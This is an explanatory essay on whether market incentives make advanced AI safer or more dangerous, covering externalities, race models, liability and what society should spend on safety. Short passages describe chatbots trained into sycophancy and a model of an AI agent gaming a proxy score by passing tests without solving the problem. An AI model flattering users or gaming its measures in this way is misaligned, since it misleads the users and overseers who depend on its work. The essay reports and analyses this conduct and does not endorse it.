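# Economic incentives and AI risk: whether markets make advanced AI less safe or more

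## What the argument claims and the economics behind it

A handful of companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These developers compete for customers, investors, researchers and computing power, and they decide how carefully to build systems that could do serious damage. Many researchers think commercial pressure leads developers to move faster and spend less on safety than would be best for everyone. Others answer that a developer's staff and owners share the danger, that customers pay for reliable systems, and that lawsuits and insurance premiums can make carelessness expensive.

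In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) set out a full version of the argument three years before OpenAI, where all three then worked, released ChatGPT. The argument has since reached governments through the *International AI Safety Report*. Bengio (2025), in the first edition, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second, warned that competition can discourage developers from reducing risk.

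Company leaders now make a version of this argument themselves. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for pacing, or holding capability development to a speed that safety work can keep up with. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) record in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that the heads of several rival companies soon voiced support. In the same month, Mills (2026) reported in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* that industry insiders thought the race might be impossible to reconcile with safety. Statements like these are weak evidence by themselves, since an executive might also want a slowdown to limit spending, a suspicion that Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* notes.

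Much of the dispute concerns transformative AI, meaning AI whose effect on the economy and society would be comparable to the industrial revolution or larger. Because the definition is based on effects, a system could meet it without resembling a human mind or threatening anyone's survival. *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, an October 2026 essay that rejects most talk of existential risk from AI, still predicts an impact on the scale of the industrial revolution, which would qualify. Scale matters to the economics because it increases both the reward for whoever builds such a system and the damage a mistake could do to people who had no say in building it.

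### The argument in five steps

1. Advanced AI could cause very large harm.
2. Safety effort, meaning the money, computing power, staff and time a developer gives to making its systems less dangerous, lowers the chance of that harm.
3. Safety effort costs the developer money or speed.
4. The developer that pays for safety effort gets only part of the benefit.
5. So developers choose less safety effort than would be best for everyone.

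Steps 1 to 4 are premises and step 5 is the conclusion. The usual objections are to different steps, and a successful objection to one step may not refute the others.

People who doubt that AI could cause a catastrophe dispute step 1. Breakthrough Journal gives little credence to claims that AI may soon act on motives of its own. But it accepts that criminals and governments could do terrible damage with AI, and that software can do such damage without being autonomous, which is nearly all that step 1 requires. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) separates severe but recoverable disasters from extinction, irreversible collapse and a permanent loss of human control, and argues that evidence for recoverable disasters does not establish the other outcomes. The incentive argument needs only the weaker claim that AI could cause a severe disaster. Extinction would be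 worse, but it would also kill the developers, which gives them a private reason to be careful that a disaster affecting only strangers would not.

Step 2 only requires that extra safety work help somewhat. Bengio and colleagues find that no combination of safeguards is perfectly reliable, but they judge that general-purpose systems are on the whole becoming more reliable and secure, which is enough for step 2. Gan (2026) points out in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that research done in the name of safety can also advance capability, and that outsiders struggle to tell it from capability research. Such research might lower one risk while bringing another forward.

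Askell and colleagues list the costs in step 3 as data collection, testing, research into social effects, and the willingness to delay or abandon a product. Gan adds computing power, because capability research, safety research and paying customers compete for the same chips. A chip running a safety experiment isn't training a stronger model or earning revenue. Researchers use the term "alignment tax" for the performance, money or time that a developer gives up for safety.

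The size of the tax depends a good deal on the value of being first. Askell and colleagues concede that late entrants to a market often do better than pioneers, because they can learn from the pioneers' research and mistakes. If that holds for AI, a developer loses little by delaying, and step 3 is much weaker. They say their analysis covers more pessimistic scenarios, in which being first brings at least a moderate advantage.

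Most of the economics, and most of the disagreement, concerns step 4. The three standard replies to it are shared danger, customer demand and legal liability, each of which describes a way for the benefit of safety to return to the company that paid for it. Returning some of the benefit reduces the shortfall in safety investment, but eliminating the shortfall would require these channels together to return nearly all of the benefit. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) illustrates how uneven the result can be, even for ordinary errors. In its analysis, companies that build products on someone else's model tend to invest more in safety than would maximise their industry's profit, while the model's provider may invest too little because its customers do not fully compensate it for the value of its safety work.

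Someone could accept all four premises and still doubt step 5, because it assumes that developers follow private incentives. Askell and colleagues make this assumption but do not find it plausible. They call it a kind of worst case, because people run these companies, many of those people care how their products affect others, and motives other than profit mostly push toward caution. Regulation can also keep safety effort above the level a company would choose. Competition pushes it down, since a developer in a race loses more from every month of delay.

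The level of caution that is "best for everyone" also depends on the benefits of AI. Developers keep only part of the value their products create, just as they bear only part of the danger, so finding that level means weighing what customers lose from a later release against the risk that bystanders avoid. People who think halting progress is itself dangerous will set that level lower than people who don't, though the two groups may agree about how companies behave.

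### The economic terms

If markets worked well and everyone knew the expected harm of each product, companies would invest the socially optimal amount in product safety, meaning the amount that is best when everyone's gains and losses are counted. Askell and colleagues start from this result. Real markets depart from it in ways that economists have named.

An externality is a cost or benefit of a decision that falls on people other than the decision-maker. When someone uses an AI image generator to make sexual pictures of a real person without consent, the victim bears a cost that does not appear in the developer's accounts. The idea also applies to dangers that no single company controls. In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, Pinter (2026) studies investors who each take the probability of an economy-wide loss from AI as given, although their combined investments help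 to determine it. None of them is reckless, but each is too small to move the total and so ignores its own effect on the risk.

People can use a public good without paying for it, and one person's use leaves no less for others. A published method for stopping models from helping to build weapons, for example, protects the public even when the developer using it spent nothing on the research. Khomyn, in *Anthropic's record US$2 trillion stock market listing highlights the growing risks*, calls AI safety as a whole a public good because each company bears only a fraction of the cost of failure but captures the rewards of moving fast. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) makes the narrower claim that safety research attracts too little investment because it has large spillovers and high upfront costs. The narrower claim is easier to defend because much safety work, such as fixing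 a fault in a company's own product, mainly benefits that company's customers.

Information asymmetry exists when one side of a transaction knows something important that the other does not. A developer knows how its model performed on internal tests for dangerous abilities, but a business deciding whether to buy access often does not. Buyers who cannot tell a safe system from a risky one have no reason to pay more for the safe one. Even developers cannot reliably predict how a new model will fail, and an overconfident developer will underinvest in safety even if it means well.

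Moral hazard is the tendency to take more risk when someone else will bear the loss. A developer whose models keep hospitals and banks running might expect the government to rescue it from collapse and so take more risks. Bengio raises this possibility and adds that the evidence for the effect in other industries is mixed.

Under limited liability, a company's owners can lose no more than they invested. If an AI system did a trillion dollars of damage and its developer had a hundred billion dollars in assets, other people would bear nine-tenths of the loss. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof when it cannot pay for the harm it might cause, and Askell and colleagues note that this may lead companies to give too little weight to catastrophes. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* finds little evidence of traditional judgment-proofness among the major developers and considers other distortions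 more important. Both positions could be right, because a rich developer can pay for many ordinary accidents but no company could pay for the largest disasters that people worry about.

The result is misallocation, which here means a division of resources between capability and safety that differs from the social optimum. Gan's baseline scenario gives 50 percent of a developer's computing power to capability research, 45 percent to customers and 5 percent to safety research, so safety gets about a tenth of the computing power used for research. A 2024 proposal by Bengio and others, which Gan cites, would give at least a third of research and development budgets to safety and ethical use. The baseline is an assumption and the proposal is a judgment, so the gap between them is not a measurement of misallocation, but it shows roughly how far companies' choices could be from the social optimum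 if the critics are right.

### Two routes from incentives to danger

Incentives can change how carefully and how fast a company builds AI. For example, a company might skip a round of testing or release a model in March instead of June. Most economic writing on AI risk is about these effects.

Incentives can also change what the company trains its systems to do. A developer that earns more when people like a chatbot's answers has a reason to train for answers people like, whether or not they are true or good for them. Bengio writes that developers often train chatbots to produce text that evaluators rate highly, and that several widely used chatbots have made statements that users approve of regardless of whether they are correct. Researchers call this sycophancy.

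Training needs a target that a computer can measure, and the target often captures only part of what the developers intend. This underlying problem is technical, so a government laboratory or a charity would face it too, but commercial pressure skews the error toward whatever sells.

Pinter asks how far the market corrects such errors. He considers an AI agent that can divert computing power from useful work to raising a "proxy score", for instance by passing a test without solving the underlying problem. As the agent diverts more, each additional unit of computing power spent on useful work becomes more valuable, so an agent that gives some weight to its owner's profit has a reason to divert less. That reason weakens when diversion also raises the chance of a loss that hits all firms together, because such a loss reduces the return on useful work more than it reduces the reward from the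 score.

The two routes need different remedies. A bigger safety budget and a later release date help when a company is rushing, but they help less when a patient, well-funded company has successfully trained a system toward the wrong goal.

### Frequent failures and rare catastrophes

As an example of product failure, Tsoy describes a travel agency's chatbot giving a customer unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking. Failures like this happen often and in public. The agency loses reputation or pays a penalty, which gives it a reason to train a safer model or pay its supplier for one. Tsoy limits his analysis to "lower-impact errors" and excludes catastrophic risks, so his findings do not apply to them.

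Very little of that feedback exists before a catastrophe. Customers have no record of past disasters to use in comparing developers, many of the victims would never have bought the product, and the damage could exceed what any company or insurer can pay. Customers can wait to see which products fail and then avoid them when the failure is a chatbot misquoting a refund policy, but Askell and colleagues warn that this strategy leaves the public exposed when a failure is irreversible.

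*A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* bases this distinction on experience in computer security. It argues that economic pressure has kept the expected losses from everyday attacks manageable, but that markets are notoriously bad at pricing externalities and rare disasters. This concession is somewhat more credible because it comes from critics of the AI safety movement.

The essay's leading example, however, is the failure of governments to prepare for pandemics. A 2019 report for the World Health Organization and the World Bank estimated that adequate preparation would cost one or two dollars per person per year in most countries. At least 11 high-level panels have issued recommendations since the influenza pandemic of 2009, and governments never carried out most of them. The essay argues that this is because voters reward spending on relief but not on preparation. Proving that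 developers neglect rare catastrophes would therefore not prove that a public body would do better.

The division into two kinds is rough. Some harms, such as news sites losing readers to chatbots, are gradual and diffuse and fit neither kind well. The two kinds may also share causes. If the flaw that makes a model give bad legal advice is related to the one that would make a stronger model dangerous, customers who pay for fewer everyday errors also help reduce the risk of catastrophe. But if the causes are unrelated, a market can make products steadily more reliable while the larger risk grows.

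### What the International AI Safety Reports conclude

The two International AI Safety Reports are the closest thing to an official survey of the subject. A team of 96 experts produced the first in January 2025, and a team of over 100 produced the second in February 2026, with advisers from about 30 countries. Neither report recommends policies.

In the 2025 edition, Bengio starts from the industry's cost structure. Training GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, cost an estimated $40 million, while answering one more question with it costs perhaps a few cents. A company with high fixed costs and low running costs can serve a huge market once it has the best product, so the leader may take most of the sales and the runner-up may struggle. A developer that could take the lead by skipping some tests therefore has a strong reason to skip them. The 2025 edition adds externalities, which it compares to pollution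 and tobacco, and the delay between a decision and its consequences. Both tend to make companies spend too little on prevention.

The evidence for this is indirect and comes from economic theory and studies of other industries, including early commercial airlines, some of which cut corners on safety procedures when margins were thin. Bengio acknowledges that "direct studies of safety investment in the AI market are currently lacking". But he also notes that a developer that releases risky models could lose its users' trust, and that over a longer period this threat might encourage more safety investment than short-term competition suggests. The airline comparison applies mainly to visible failures, since an air crash kills paying passengers and makes the news. The 2025 edition's case for catastrophes without precedent rests almost entirely on theory.

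Bengio and colleagues (2026) list market failures as one of four groups of obstacles to managing AI risk, alongside gaps in scientific understanding, information asymmetries, and the difficulty of designing and coordinating institutions. They write that market dynamics may keep company incentives from matching the socially optimal level of protection, especially where harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. A developer that postpones a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less careful rival, and governments that see AI as a strategic asset face a similar choice. They also find it unclear whether existing liability law suits general-purpose AI, because responsibility for a harm may be spread across the developer, the company that built the application, the company that deployed it and the user.

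They also report movement in the other direction, with twelve companies publishing or updating safety frameworks in 2025, although there is limited evidence on how well such voluntary measures work over time. In discussing market failure, they do not estimate how far actual safety effort falls below the optimum.

Economists returned to the question in late 2026, mostly with theoretical work. In what he calls an exploratory exercise, Pinter asked frontier language models for plausible numbers to use in his account of AI agents and market discipline. Their central answers implied that relatively little computing power is diverted for now, but their adverse scenarios implied much larger losses.

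## How far developers bear the risk they create, and what society would pay to reduce it

An AI system that killed everyone would also kill the people who built it. Some critics of the incentive argument infer that a rational, fully informed developer would have no reason to race. They accept that AI has externalities, as any technology does, but they think the main danger comes from ignorance. Nobody can predict well what widespread AI use will do over several decades, so developers may act unwisely even if they are no more selfish than anyone else.

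### Ignorance and externality

A company may knowingly put other people at risk, or it may underestimate the danger, and the two problems have different remedies. For the first, a government can tax the activity or regulate it to the same effect. A tax works less well for the second, partly because the officials who set the rate may underestimate the danger just as much. Better information would help more, so the government would do better to fund testing, forecasting and research on how AI is likely to affect the world.

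An externality or ignorance can lead a developer to spend too little on safety. The cause is an externality if the developer would still spend too little with perfect foresight and unchanged incentives. It is ignorance if the developer would still spend too little when it had to pay for every harm but knew no more than it does now. The critics expect a developer with perfect foresight to spend enough on safety, at least when the danger is extinction.

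Real developers probably have both problems, and the externality can worsen their ignorance if spillovers lead them to do too little safety research.

Competition can also make honest mistakes more dangerous. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* lists the winner's curse among the distortions in a young industry with many venture-backed start-ups. The winner's curse comes from auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize. Suppose five developers estimate the risk of releasing the same kind of system at 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 percent, and the true figure is 5 percent. Their estimates are right on average, but the developer that believes 1 percent will probably release first, and everyone else will live with its mistake. (The article's author works for a company that insures AI, so he has a commercial interest in distortions that insurers might correct.)

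The shared-danger objection can also be tested. If developers wanted everyone to slow down but could not do so alone without falling behind, they would lobby for limits on the whole industry. Critics used to point out that developers were not doing this and infer that they did not want a slower pace. The public calls for pacing in September 2026 weaken that inference, though an executive risks much less by endorsing a slowdown in an essay than by backing a law that would bind the company.

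### What a small reduction in risk is worth, and to whom

Suppose a safety measure would lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone by 0.1 percentage points, from 1 percent to 0.9 percent. A developer worth $1 trillion would lose its entire value in the catastrophe. To the company, the measure is therefore worth 0.1 percent of $1 trillion, or $1 billion.

US government agencies value safety rules at around $10 million for each death they prevent. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) uses the same convention. At that rate, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion, and a measure that lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth $3.4 trillion. That is 3,400 times what the measure is worth to the company, even without counting people in other countries.

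A developer that considered only its own value would pay $900 million for the measure but not $2 billion, although the country would gain at any price up to $3.4 trillion. The developer does bear the risk, as the critics say, because it stands to lose everything it has, but that is a small part of what everyone together stands to lose.

The company's value leaves out the lives of its own people, but counting them changes little. If 10,000 staff and major owners each valued their lives at $10 million, the measure would be worth another $100 million to them. An executive who valued his life at $10 billion would add only $10 million.

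A fair comparison must also include the benefits of AI that go to people other than the developer. Suppose the measure delays a release by a month, which costs the developer $5 billion in profit and its customers $20 billion in benefits. The developer breaks even if the delay lowers the risk by 0.5 percentage points. Society, which loses $25 billion in total, breaks even at about 0.0007 percentage points. The reduction in risk needed to justify the delay is therefore almost 700 times as large for the developer as for society.

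The gap is this wide only because the example assumes that everyone dies. An accident that killed 1,000 people and bankrupted the developer would destroy $10 billion worth of lives and $1 trillion of company value, so the owners would lose more than the victims. The two losses would be equal at about 100,000 deaths. Shared danger is therefore a good reason to expect developers to guard against accidents that would ruin the company without devastating a country, but a much weaker reason to expect them to guard against the disasters at the centre of the debate.

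People who run AI companies may care about strangers, which narrows the gap between their interests and society's. AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022) explains why this concern may not close the gap. In one example, a person must decide whether to deploy the largest model yet built. She believes that models above some size threaten humanity, and she sees a 1 percent chance that this one is large enough. If she values the future of humanity at ten times her career, a 1 percent chance of losing that future counts as a tenth of a career. Calling off the project would set her career back by more than that, so she deploys the model.

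Customers can reason in the same way. AI Impacts describes a client choosing between an AI lawyer for $100 and a human lawyer for $10,000. The client believes that handing resources to such systems is gradually disempowering humanity, and is troubled by this, but one purchase adds very little to the problem and saves $9,900. The client is more tempted when the harm is decades away, or when they expect other people to use the systems regardless.

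Both examples depend on each person's share of the danger being small. At a 50 percent chance of disaster, the person with the large model would give up the equivalent of five careers by deploying it, so she would stop. The shared-danger objection is strongest when developers believe disaster is likely and near.

### How much risk is worth taking

Society might also choose to take some risk, because AI could make people much richer. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, models this choice in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023). He supposes that AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year, compared with average American growth of about 2 percent, and that each year of using it carries a 1 percent chance of killing everyone. Society decides how many years to use AI before stopping.

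Whether society should keep using AI for another year depends on how much a year of life is worth relative to a year's consumption. In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and annual consumption per person is about $40,000, a ratio of roughly 6. Another year of AI brings 10 percent growth and a 1 percent chance of losing a year of life worth six times consumption, which is an expected loss of 6 percent of consumption. The gain is larger than the expected loss, so continuing is worthwhile. The ratio rises as people get richer, because extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more. Society should stop when the ratio reaches 10, because the expected loss then equals the gain.

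How quickly the ratio rises depends on risk aversion, which in this model measures how fast the value of an extra dollar falls as a person gets richer. Under log utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing, and the ratio reaches 10 only after consumption has grown 55-fold. That takes 40 years, and by then the accumulated chance of extinction is 33 percent.

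Log utility corresponds to a risk-aversion coefficient of 1. With a coefficient of 2, society stops after four and a half years, when consumption is 57 percent higher and the accumulated risk is 4 percent. With a coefficient of 3, it stops when the accumulated risk is about 2 percent. The results also depend on how large the annual risk is. If each year of AI carried a 2 percent chance of extinction, the first year would cost 12 percent of consumption and bring only 10 percent growth, so society should never start, whichever coefficient applies.

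In a second version of the model, society faces the whole risk once, when it adopts AI. Jones calculates the largest risk worth accepting, first if AI only raises growth to 10 percent, and then if it also cuts the annual death rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent.

| Risk-aversion coefficient | Faster growth only | Faster growth and half the mortality |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost log utility) | 35% | 57% |
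| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

In slides from August 2025, Jones rounds these results to 33 percent with log utility, "2% or less" with coefficients of 2 or 3, and 25 percent if AI also halves mortality. "2% or less" matches the results only for a coefficient of 3.

Longer lives make such a difference because they offset the danger directly. Someone who wants to live will accept some risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for a large enough cut in the risk of dying of cancer. Extra consumption offsets the danger less well, because a rich person gains little from a fourth television. With a coefficient of 2 and no change in mortality, even infinite consumption would justify a risk of only 7 percent.

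Caring more about future generations can raise or lower the risk a society should accept. If AI brings only wealth, a society that gives the future more weight should accept less risk, because it has more to lose. If AI also halves mortality, Jones finds that the acceptable risk can exceed 90 percent, because every later generation would live longer. Few people would act on that number, which follows from adding up years of life across all future people, a disputed way to value the future.

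### When developers and the public disagree about risk

Jones wonders in an aside whether entrepreneurs are less risk-averse than other people. If they are, developers could take more risk than the public wants even if they were fully informed and gave everyone's life equal weight. Suppose a developer and the public agree that the one-time risk is 10 percent. By the table, a developer with log utility should go ahead, but a public with a risk-aversion coefficient of 2 should refuse, because its limit is about 5 percent. More information would not settle this disagreement, because both sides already agree on the risk.

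Unequal gains can have the same effect even when attitudes to risk are identical. Suppose two people have log utility and start at average consumption. If AI succeeds, one will consume ten times as much and the other 20 percent more. By Jones's arithmetic, the first person has reason to accept a 28 percent risk of death, and the second only 3 percent. Founders and early employees who own shares are closer to the first person than most of the public is.

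Wealth has the opposite effect. Jones notes that people with low consumption have more to gain from growth and should be readier to gamble, while rich people already have good lives to lose. Many leaders of AI companies are very rich, so by this reasoning they should be unusually cautious. We cannot tell from the model which effect is stronger, and it omits motives other than money, such as power or a place in history.

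The possibility of longer lives also changes the earlier calculation about a month's delay. If AI would halve the death rate as soon as it arrived, each month of waiting would mean about 140,000 more American deaths, a loss of $1.4 trillion at $10 million per life. Society would then want the delay only if it lowered the risk by at least 0.04 percentage points. The developer's threshold of 0.5 points would be about 12 times society's, rather than almost 700 times. People who expect AI to cure diseases quickly therefore have a coherent reason to think that private and social incentives are closer than the earlier calculation suggests.

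Jones calls the annual risks of 1 and 2 percent "completely made up", and Stanford GSB (2024) reports his warning that the results are neither predictive nor prescriptive. The model treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of a tenth of the population, though many people would consider extinction far worse. It also includes no way for society to make AI safer.

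### What society should pay for safety

In the 2025 spending model, Jones takes the development of AI as given and calculates what share of its income society should spend on lowering the risk.

Jones begins with Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of around 0.3 percent. Americans cut economic activity in response, which cost nearly 4 percent of GDP. If AI is at least as dangerous, a similar sacrifice might be reasonable. Jones puts limited weight on the comparison, since the pandemic was short and there is little reason to think 4 percent was the right amount. The incentives also differ. Much of the lost activity came from people who lowered their own risk by staying at home, whereas someone worried about AI cannot do much to lower theirs through personal caution.

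If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). The benefit lasts for the rest of a person's life, so the cost can reasonably be spread over several years. If the danger arrives within two decades, paying $100,000 to remove it comes to 5 or 6 percent of income a year.

That would be the price of removing the risk completely, which no one knows how to do. The model therefore includes the effectiveness of spending, and Jones arrives at this rule for the best amount:

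**s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V**

Here *s* is the share of income that society spends on reducing the risk, so the left side is the ratio of safety spending to consumption. On the right, *η* is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent, *δ* is the risk itself, and *V* is the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption. Jones suggests 0.01 for *η* and 1 percent for *δ*. If a life is valued at $10 million and consumption is $56,000 a year, *V* is about 180. The product of the three is 0.018, so society would spend about 1.8 percent of GDP on reducing the risk.

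The full model replaces the fixed value of *η* with diminishing returns, so each extra dollar reduces the risk by less than the one before. In the baseline, the risk arrives after ten years and is 1 percent if society does nothing. Spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that removable part, lowering the risk from 1 percent to 0.75 percent. On these assumptions, Jones finds that society should spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the risk to 0.67 percent.

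Changing one assumption at a time moves the answer a good deal:

- If the initial risk is 0.5 percent, the best share falls to 8.3 percent of GDP.
- If spending can remove only a fifth of the risk, however much society spends, the share is 5.9 percent.
- If a year's GDP eliminates a fifth of the removable risk, the share is 7.2 percent. If it eliminates four-fifths, the share is 12.5 percent, which is less than in the baseline because society needs to buy less of something that works so well.
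- If people also care about a future population as large as today's, the share rises to 29.5 percent.

Because nobody knows the true values, Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen values. For example, the initial risk varied from 0 to 2 percent, and the share of it that could be removed varied from none to all. The optimal spending to reduce the risk averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent of GDP in about 65 percent of the runs and zero in 33 percent. When he allowed initial risks of up to 10 percent, the average rose to 20.7 percent of GDP, and the share of runs with no spending fell to 12.8 percent.

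The simulations in which the best level of spending is zero mostly combine a small risk with ineffective spending. Starting from the baseline, spending stops being worthwhile if it becomes one-fifth as effective, or if the initial risk is 0.1 percent. A person can therefore accept all of Jones's reasoning about the value of life and still oppose large safety budgets because they doubt the money would achieve much. No one has measured how such spending affects extinction risk, so the simulations draw the size of the effect from a range that Jones chose.

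### A problem with the baseline result

The 15.8 percent figure is hard to reconcile with the value-of-life calculation that motivates it. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person at current incomes. In the model, that spending lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. Even removing the entire 1 percent risk would be worth only $100,000.

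The cause appears to be a mismatch of units. The model measures the benefit in years of consumption but compares it with the consumption lost in only one of the ten years of spending. Counting all ten years reverses the baseline result, and the best amount to spend becomes zero. With the other assumptions unchanged, spending becomes worthwhile once the initial risk exceeds about 2.4 percent. At an initial risk of 5 percent, the best amount is about 8 percent of GDP a year.

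A break-even calculation needs fewer assumptions. Gilson (2026), in an interview with Jones, puts 1 percent of US GDP at more than $310 billion a year, so spending that much for ten years would cost about $3.1 trillion. If each of 340 million American lives is valued at $10 million, the spending would break even by lowering the chance that everyone dies by about 0.09 percentage points. That is about a fiftieth of the risk for someone who puts it at 5 percent, and nearly all of it for someone who puts it at 0.1 percent.

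Smaller programmes can justify their cost with a smaller reduction in risk. Jones says in his slides that spending a third of 1 percent of GDP, or about $100 billion a year, is straightforward to justify. Over a decade, that spending would have to lower the risk by at least 0.03 percentage points to be worthwhile. For an extra $10 billion a year, the figure is 0.003 points, or three chances in 100,000. The case for spending somewhat more than now is therefore much stronger than the case for any of the headline percentages.

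### What funders and developers spend now

No one publishes a full account of spending on AI safety. Philanthropy is the easiest part to count. The published figures and estimates for the largest funders add up to roughly $550 million for 2025, of which Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gave about $400 million. Plans and projections for 2026 come to about $1.8 billion. Both totals may count some grants twice, because funders sometimes give through one another. They leave out safety work inside AI companies, as well as government institutes and most university research.

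Company spending is much harder to estimate. In the opinion column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Olson (2026) says that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight, and that investment in their jobs is like a rounding error compared with the money for stronger models. If the flight carried 300 people, and each cost $2 million a year in pay, computing power and overheads, they would cost $600 million a year in total. The cost per person is a guess, and it could be several times too low if these people run large experiments that need a lot of computing power.

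*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) takes another approach, counting the safety research that companies publish and comparing its volume with their reputations for taking safety seriously. A reader's comment on the paper points out a serious weakness in this method. Companies keep most of their work on making language models more capable private, so safety looks like a larger part of their research than it is. Google DeepMind also publishes a lot of research in the natural sciences, which makes safety look like a smaller part of its output than it would if the count covered only language models.

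These sources are too rough to support a precise total, but even large errors would leave spending far below Jones's benchmark. If the leading developers together spent $200 billion a year on computing power and gave 5 percent of it to safety research, the share in Gan's baseline scenario, safety research would get $10 billion. Philanthropy would bring the total to about $12 billion, or roughly 0.04 percent of GDP. Gilson quotes Jones as saying that the right number is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

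Dividing safety budgets by all AI investment makes the developers look more negligent than they are. The largest technology companies plan to invest hundreds of billions of dollars in 2026, much of it in data centres for AI. That money pays for buildings, chips and power equipment that will serve many kinds of customers for years, while the safety figures mostly cover one year of salaries and grants. The developers also use only part of this capacity. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, estimates that OpenAI used only 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta together probably used less than half.

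The growth rates of safety and computing budgets matter as well as their current ratio. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic's spending on computing power is rising fourfold each year. At that rate, even a safety budget that doubled every year would shrink by half annually relative to spending on computing power.

### Whether the gap means that society spends too little

One reply is that more money would buy little extra safety. Experienced researchers are scarce, and a field that spends a few billion dollars could not absorb $300 billion next year without wasting most of it. Some of the money might also pay for work that makes AI more capable. If this reply is right, the true value of *η* is near zero for large increases in spending, and little or no spending would be optimal in Jones's own model.

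But a society can also pay for safety by giving up income. The 4 percent of GDP in the Covid comparison was lost output, most of which was not research spending. Similarly, a country would give up income if it released powerful systems six months later or restricted them to narrow uses such as medicine. Jones raises both options, and neither requires a large supply of safety researchers. But they only postpone the danger unless people use the extra time to learn how to reduce it.

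Defenders of the companies argue instead that the usual counts miss commercial safety work. An engineer who stops a model from inventing legal cases, or who secures its servers against thieves, may not belong to a safety team or publish anything, and a charity's grant database would not record the work. The training methods that make a chatbot follow instructions serve both safety and sales, so an accountant could put the same budget under either heading.

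This reply partly answers headcounts like Olson's, and developers probably spend several times as much on safety, broadly defined, as the narrow counts suggest. It is a weaker answer to the concern about catastrophes, because the calculations above are about protection that mostly benefits people who never pay for it. If the uncounted work also lowers the risk of catastrophe, the shortfall is smaller than it looks, but spending totals cannot show whether it does.

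Grace and colleagues surveyed more than 2,500 people who had published in leading AI outlets. Respondents broadly agreed that research on reducing AI's risks should have a higher priority, though they disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity. Jones reports that their median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on how the question was worded, and that the averages were above 10 percent.

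The survey deserves some weight because most respondents were not safety specialists asking for their own budgets. Their risk estimates are less persuasive, since skill at building AI systems does not make someone good at forecasting unprecedented events. But the estimates matter for the spending question because, under Jones's other assumptions and with the units corrected, a 5 percent risk would justify large budgets and a 1 percent risk would not. The respondents who called for higher priority did not say how much more to spend. They could also have given that answer either because companies neglect harm to outsiders or because nobody yet understands the systems well enough, so it fits both explanations for the shortfall.

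## How a race between developers lowers safety effort

A developer that wants to spend more on safety may hold back because a rival would use the delay to overtake it. If every developer reasons this way, they all take more risk than any of them would without rivals. This is the central worry about races, competitions in which the prize for finishing first is so large that speed is worth more to each rival than to all of them together.

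Mathematical models of races are useful for working out what increases the pressure to neglect safety, such as the number of rivals, how much each would mind losing, and what they know about one another. They cannot be used to estimate how likely a catastrophe is, because the modellers choose the numbers.

### A simple race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between *n* teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, its project has a 70 percent chance of succeeding and a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster that hits every team.

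A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the team's enmity towards its rivals. A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who succeeds, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Ordinary commercial interests can create high enmity without any hatred. If losing the race would bankrupt a company, its shareholders would lose their whole investment whether a rival succeeded or a disaster happened, so their enmity is close to 1. Its employees would survive a bankruptcy, so theirs is probably lower.

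The number *μ* measures how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. When *μ* is large, the teams usually differ a lot in ability, and skipping precautions rarely changes who wins.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real situation, because organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. All the teams then face the same choice, so they choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety level by a small amount *ε*, two things change:

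- Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *se* more than losing, because the project succeeds with probability *s* and the team then gets 1 instead of 1 − *e*. The gain is therefore *εse*/*μ*.
- Its own project becomes more dangerous by *ε*. This matters only if the team would have won anyway, which has probability 1/*n*, so the loss is *ε*/*n*.

The teams are in equilibrium, meaning that none of them can do better by changing its own choice, when the gain equals the loss:

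**s = μ / (en)**

If the formula gives a number above 1, the teams take full precautions. The risk of disaster is 1 − *s*.

With two teams, *μ* = 1 and *e* = 1, the safety level is 0.5 and the risk is 50 percent. If both teams started at 0.9, either could cut its safety by one percentage point and raise its chance of winning by one point. This would increase its chance of winning safely by 0.9 points, while the extra danger would reduce that chance by only half a point, because the team would have won only half the time. Both teams therefore keep cutting until they reach 0.5, where the gain and the loss are equal.

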